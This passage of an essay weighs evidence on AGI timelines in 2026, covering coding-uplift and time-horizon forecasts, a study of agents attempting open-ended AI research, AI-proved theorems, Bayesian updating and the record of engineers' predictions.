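The AI Futures Project had already revised its forecasts twice in 2026. In April, it reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder, the matching milestone for programmers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the dates barely changed, but Lifland and colleagues switched their preferred method from time horizons to "coding uplift", or how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

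The uplift method subtracts 1 from the speed-up, because a speed-up of 1 means no help, and extrapolates the growth of the remainder. For example, if an engineer works 1.5 times as fast with AI in January and twice as fast in July, the gain has doubled from 0.5 to 1 in six months. On that trend, the engineer would work three times as fast the next January and five times as fast the following July. But if the engineer had overstated both speeds by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's early trial did, the true speeds would be 1 and 1.33. The January gain would then be zero, so there would be no growth rate to extrapolate.

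Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the progress they could measure had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, and they later revised the figure to about 75%. AI's effect on research can still be ahead of the scenario's schedule if models become useful to researchers at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed.

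People who expect rapid progress disagree about the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also thinks people should have changed their minds earlier, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. Karpathy gave his ten-year forecast to Dwarkesh Patel in 2025, and Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

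### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, a little above the 2019 to 2025 trend, which pointed to slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR's 19 longest software tasks would each take a person more than eight hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

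METR's November figure comes from harder tasks, so it can't be used to judge which forecast was better. Cotra was wrong only about how quickly agents would improve at software, which is step 1 of the argument. Steps 3 and 4 could still be weaker than they look.

Cotra also questioned whether horizons will mean much once they reach several weeks. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug, because each step depends on what the last one revealed, but they can share a month-long project, with one building the checkout page while another builds the stock list. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it.

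Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, and could keep much more detailed records than a human team would. How much of AI research can be divided this way matters for step 2. A mathematician who spends a year on one hard conjecture may have no smaller tasks to hand out, and some AI research may be like that.

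By November, Cotra thought Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year.

### Work that is easy to check

Agents may have become good at coding because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the results, which it can't do for most other work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. If they are right, rapid progress in coding is a poor guide to progress in law, management or choosing a research project.

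Even within software, agents do much better on tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on especially easy-to-check software tasks are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four and thinks more than 100 is plausible. At 20 times, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would, half the time, finish easily checked projects that take a person six working weeks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons are shorter than on METR's. An agent's success at writing a whole compiler is therefore much weaker evidence about how it would handle an engineer's ordinary week than the size of the project suggests. The author still took the results as a reason to expect faster progress, because agents that are more useful for AI research can speed up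 that research.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested for the chasm in AI research. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

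Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all of the engineering, including fixing faults on rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no solution existed.

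The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again. Both had more than half of their budget for model use left at the end, so more money alone would probably not have helped.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Some of its leading authors are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The models were not the strongest available at the time and are now several months old. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program produced similar failures, which makes it less likely that the choice of model or program caused them.

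Even if the result holds for newer models, it may not block step 3. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving a known score. If most progress comes from making training cheaper or raising benchmark results, agents could speed it up greatly without writing a good paper. But a company that needs a new idea about how models learn would still depend on people.

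### Organisations that change slowly

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI improves, and that this will determine how quickly AI has an effect. In medicine, for example, AI could find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and want to know whether drug testing could safely become quicker. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

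This is a strong reason to expect jobs to change more slowly than AI does, but a much weaker reason to expect AGI to arrive late. A system could have all the abilities of the human mind while most hospitals and banks still used older software. AI companies can also adopt a new model the day they finish training it, so step 3 needs little cooperation from slower organisations. Those organisations could delay step 4 if AI has to learn other professions from experience in real workplaces, because they would first have to allow it to work there.

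### Open-ended work and major theorems

Supporters of the argument can reply that AI is also getting better at open-ended work, as Kinniment and colleagues found. Kirgis and colleagues saw signs of this too. Early trial runs without the model's step-by-step reasoning produced much worse papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol found a realistic dataset while the other agents mostly used artificial ones. In an earlier experiment, a similar set-up with an older Claude model built and released an iPhone app without help.

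A model can improve on both kinds of task while the gap between them grows. If its score rises from 40% to 90% on tasks that are easy to check and from 10% to 30% on open-ended ones, its open-ended score has tripled, but the gap has doubled. The reply shows that open-ended work is not beyond AI's reach, but not that AI will master it by 2028.

AI reviewers could help close the gap. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, they raised many of the same objections as the human experts. If models can recognise poor research more reliably than they can avoid it, developers could reward research that passes an AI review, much as they reward code that passes tests. But both papers reviewed were poor, so the study doesn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

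AI has also proved major theorems. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that it contains a completely new construction. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was proved with AI.

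These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that AI can only rearrange existing human ideas. They are weaker evidence against the verifiability objection, because proofs are among the easiest things to check once they exist. OpenAI's came with a version that a computer can verify line by line. Proving theorems also tolerates failure better than engineering does. A system can fail a thousand times before it proves a great theorem and still succeed, but a payment system that fails once in a thousand transactions has a serious problem. The proofs raise the chance that AI will find new ideas for AI research, especially where a quick experiment can test them. They don't show that AI can decide which questions are worth asking, because mathematicians had already chosen the problems.

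### How far coding should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability after seeing evidence, helps show where people disagree. To take invented numbers, suppose someone thought a few years ago that there was a 20% chance of AGI by 2030. Coding agents then improved a great deal. Suppose that improvement had a 90% chance of happening if AGI was coming by 2030, and a 50% chance if it wasn't.

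In 100 imaginary worlds, 20 have AGI by 2030, and 18 of those see the progress in coding. The other 80 don't have AGI by then, but 40 of them see the same progress. Of the 58 worlds with such good coding agents, 18 therefore have early AGI, which is 31%. With q as the chance of seeing the progress if AGI is not near, the formula is:

P(AGI by 2030) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × q)

| Chance of the same progress if AGI is not near (q) | Revised chance of AGI by 2030 |
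|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 53% |

Nearly everyone can agree on 0.9 as the probability of seeing this progress if AGI is near, since AI that is about to match people at everything would probably be good at coding first. They disagree about q, the probability of seeing it if AGI is not near. People who think coding is special because it is easy to check will choose about 0.8, and better agents will hardly change their estimate of whether AGI is near. Those who think large software projects require planning, understanding vague requests and learning unfamiliar subjects will choose a lower number, because an AI that can do all that must already be fairly general.

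Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence several times. Longer time horizons, more merged code and wider use of agents all follow largely from models getting better at coding. Treating them as three independent pieces of evidence, each with a probability of 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.5 if it isn't, would raise the forecast from 20% to 59%. If they share a cause, the second and third should add little to the 31% that the first gives alone.

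Evidence deserves more weight if it would be rare unless AGI was near. Suppose agents had a 50% chance of passing a demanding test of open-ended research if AGI was due by 2030, and only a 5% chance if it wasn't. Passing would raise a 20% forecast of AGI by 2030 to 71%, and failing would lower it to 12%. METR's finding that AI progress has sped up may also be stronger evidence than better coding alone, because agents could be excellent at coding without making models improve any faster. But outsiders can be much more confident that agents have improved than that AI progress has sped up.

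### Whether engineers are well placed to judge

Engineers know things about coding agents that benchmarks miss. They see fixes that pass every test but break a customer's report a month later, and agents that misunderstand a request because nobody wrote down why the old system works as it does. This is useful evidence for steps 1 and 2. Engineers also know how long their employers take to approve a new tool, so they may be better than AI researchers at predicting how fast companies will change.

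Steps 3 and 4 are mostly outside engineers' experience. An engineer who builds hotel booking software learns little at work about how much computing power AI research needs, or how well AI can diagnose a patient. Even engineers' impressions of coding can be unreliable. The developers in METR's early trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Some engineers also use old models. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an engineer whose employer takes seven months to approve a new model is using one whose time horizon is about a quarter of the newest model's. That engineer could accurately describe the failures they see and still be wrong about what AI can do.

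Nobody seems to have systematically recorded engineers' forecasts about AI and checked how they turned out. Well-known engineers' predictions are an incomplete substitute, and their record is mixed. Simon Willison was right that coding would be an exception in 2025, while Andrej Karpathy's account of how useful agents were to him changed within about two months. People are also more likely to remember a prediction that came true or failed spectacularly than one that was roughly right.

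In a small test of expert forecasts, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their coauthors for predictions before sharing any results. The coauthors work on AI research, evaluation and policy, so they aren't a sample of engineers. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance, and ten of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. They were most clearly wrong about the engineering, where they were too pessimistic. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents solved all but one of the technical problems.

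At least one older forecast by a technologist missed in the other direction, by predicting AGI too early. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s, and Legg still expects it close to then. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. Only Moravec's first forecast has clearly failed, because the other dates are still in the future.

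Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 can be tested sooner than forecasts with later dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance of coming true, using a definition of powerful AI precise enough to check, but credited the company for making a prediction at all. Engineers could build a better forecasting record of their own by choosing ten tasks from their work before each new model comes out and writing down which ones they expect it to finish.
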